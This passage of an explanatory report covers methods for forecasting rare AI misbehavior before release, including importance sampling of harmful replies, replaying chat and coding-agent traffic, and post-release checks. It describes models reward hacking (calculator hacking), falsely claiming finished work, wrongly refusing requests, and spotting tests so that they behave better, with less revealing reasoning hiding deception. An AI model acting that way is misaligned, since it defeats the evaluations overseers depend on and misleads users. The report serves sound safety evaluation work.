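The detection limit follows from that assumption. A behavior with a true rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of this size, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten unknown kinds of behavior at least this common, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

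The search found nothing new, but a behavior just below the limit could still occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million conversations. The evidence that the audit detects what it should is also weak. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is a single case, judged in hindsight, of a fairly common behavior.

Evaluators can find rarer failures by sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and then reweighting the results. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable data for safety evaluation. Sampling this way still can't reveal a failure that none of the old conversations would trigger.

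#### Rare replies to a single request

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on another try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried 313 harmful requests on several small models. With randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. A test suite that tries each request once will miss most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer.

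As behaviors get rarer, plain sampling soon takes too many samples to be practical. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a behavior is much rarer than 1 in *n*, then *n* samples will almost always contain no cases. The tester then can't tell a probability of 1 in 10 billion from one that is 10 billion times smaller.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely, sample from this altered model, and correct for the alteration:

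estimated probability = average of [(1 if the reply is harmful, otherwise 0) × (its probability under the original model ÷ its probability under the altered one)]

Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 replies to find one harmful case. In tests, the method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling.

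Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by changing the model's weights, without needing any examples of the failure to start from. For events defined by which tokens appear, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. They tested it only on two small models, because checking such estimates takes an enormous number of samples.

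Both methods require access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It generates prompts from an artificial distribution, keeps the ones that produce the worst replies, generates variations on those, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst 10% of prompts, and 20% of the final set produce replies past the danger threshold, the estimated probability of such a reply is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

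Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long replies. They warn against treating the results as rates in deployment, because real users don't write such prompts.

#### From one request to many

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely the worst request is to get a harmful reply when there are many more requests than anyone has tested. It measures that chance for each tested request and extrapolates from the ten highest. In its formula, the logarithm of the worst request's chance shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold, so the chance itself rises.

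For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a chance of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Their method relies on later requests resembling the tested ones, which is doubtful for attackers, who adapt. Even harmless-looking rewording can change the risk a great deal. In Angell and colleagues' tests, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For one paraphrase of the question, the chance was 19%.

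These methods can give the compliance rate for a rare, severe stratum, but the test designer still needs an estimate of how often people send such requests.

### Replaying an agent's work

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because each step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since. One coding job can involve hundreds of tool calls, and recreating the original conditions for all of them is often impractical. Letting an untested model act on live systems instead could cause the harm the company wants to forecast.

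Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model invent the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with GPT-5.4 in Codex, the company's coding agent, and used them to simulate the internal release of GPT-5.5. The model that played the tools had four aids:

- the original record, so that it could repeat earlier results and errors
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
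- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same job, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The simulated tools also ran on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have overlooked mistakes that a different model or a person would notice. In a more direct check, the team replayed GPT-5.4's jobs with GPT-5.4 itself, and the misalignment rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. The replay predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The paper doesn't compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's later behavior, so the evidence for agent forecasts is weaker than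 for chat forecasts.

The original record also helps less when the new model does the job differently, as a much more capable model often will. OpenAI's employees presumably have little reason to ask a coding agent for ransomware, so the study tests how an agent misbehaves during legitimate work. A company that wants to forecast misuse would have to replay its customers' jobs. OpenAI has kept using the method, and its GPT-5.6 system card contains forecasts based on both ChatGPT and internal traffic.

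### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Evaluators without private traffic can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. They were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

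This result is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that replaying WildChat even revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. But single forecasts can be far worse than the average. An evaluator would have to allow for an error of about 11 times in either direction to cover 95% of them.

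In six categories of behavior linked to agents, including false claims about tools and finished work, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. WildChat is therefore unsuitable for forecasting how an agent will behave over a long job.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which makes some kinds of dishonesty harder to detect. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, the average error for misalignment categories rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold without access to that reasoning, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

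Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios to test models. The two rankings of these eleven models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

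Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, in which case neither ranking provides much evidence about rare, severe harm. An OpenAI model may also rate other OpenAI models too highly. Nobody has checked WildChat forecasts against another company's private traffic, where they may work less well because WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models.

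### Why models recognize ordinary tests

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users, and no weighting can correct for that. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use:

| Source of the transcript | Share classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 98.9–100% |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% |

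Ordinary tests are easy to recognize by their format. Many contain exam-style questions or instructions to put the answer in a file called solution.py. A replayed conversation begins with what a real person wrote, so it has few such signs. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not suspect one unprompted, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. These appeared in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unintended goals, but in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. In the forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' paper, one participant wrote that tool errors and unexpected file changes can also prompt such suspicions, both in real use and in replays. A poor tool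 simulation could therefore make an agent suspect a test.

These figures may not hold for newer models. The news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests of Astra much less useful. OpenAI also says that misbehavior has become harder to detect from Astra's reasoning.

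Lower monitorability affects replays too, because the graders rely on the model's reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. For instance, they count a made-up fact as deception only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was false. If a new model's reasoning reveals less, the measured rate of deception will fall even if the model deceives people as often as before.

### What to do after release

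After release, the company should apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic. Williams and colleagues took their GPT-5.4 sample from the second and third weeks after release, which leaves out the first days, when many people are probably trying the model out. They checked whether they had missed any kind of misbehavior, whether they had predicted the direction of each change, and how far off each predicted rate was.

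If the forecast misses by a lot, the company should find out why before changing it. It can replay the new model on the model's own traffic, as the team did, to see whether the replay environment caused the error. It should also have people read some of the flagged replies. When GPT-5.5 got a low score on a test for hateful content, OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate disallowed text, and its policy permits the model to translate such text.

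If the mix of requests has changed, the company can update the weights in its test suite. To do this, it needs to classify a sample of the requests as well as the replies. In the suite with four strata, dual-use requests made up 0.9% of traffic, and the forecast was 11,250 wrongful refusals per million requests. If dual-use requests were 2% of traffic, with correspondingly fewer benign ones, the forecast would rise to 12,790.

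The company should also decide before release how large a forecast error will trigger a revision, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards. With a median error of 1.5-fold, a trigger at that level would go off for about half of all categories. A twofold trigger would have gone off for five of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, which is few enough to investigate.

Rare categories also need a minimum number of cases before a doubling triggers a revision. If the forecast is 1 in 100,000 and the company samples 200,000 replies, it should expect two bad ones, but it will find four or more about 14% of the time by chance. Requiring at least ten cases as well as a doubling would reduce false alarms to about 3% or less for any category. The company should also investigate a sharp fall, since less revealing reasoning or a faulty grader could cause it. For catastrophic harms, a single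 confirmed case should trigger a revision.
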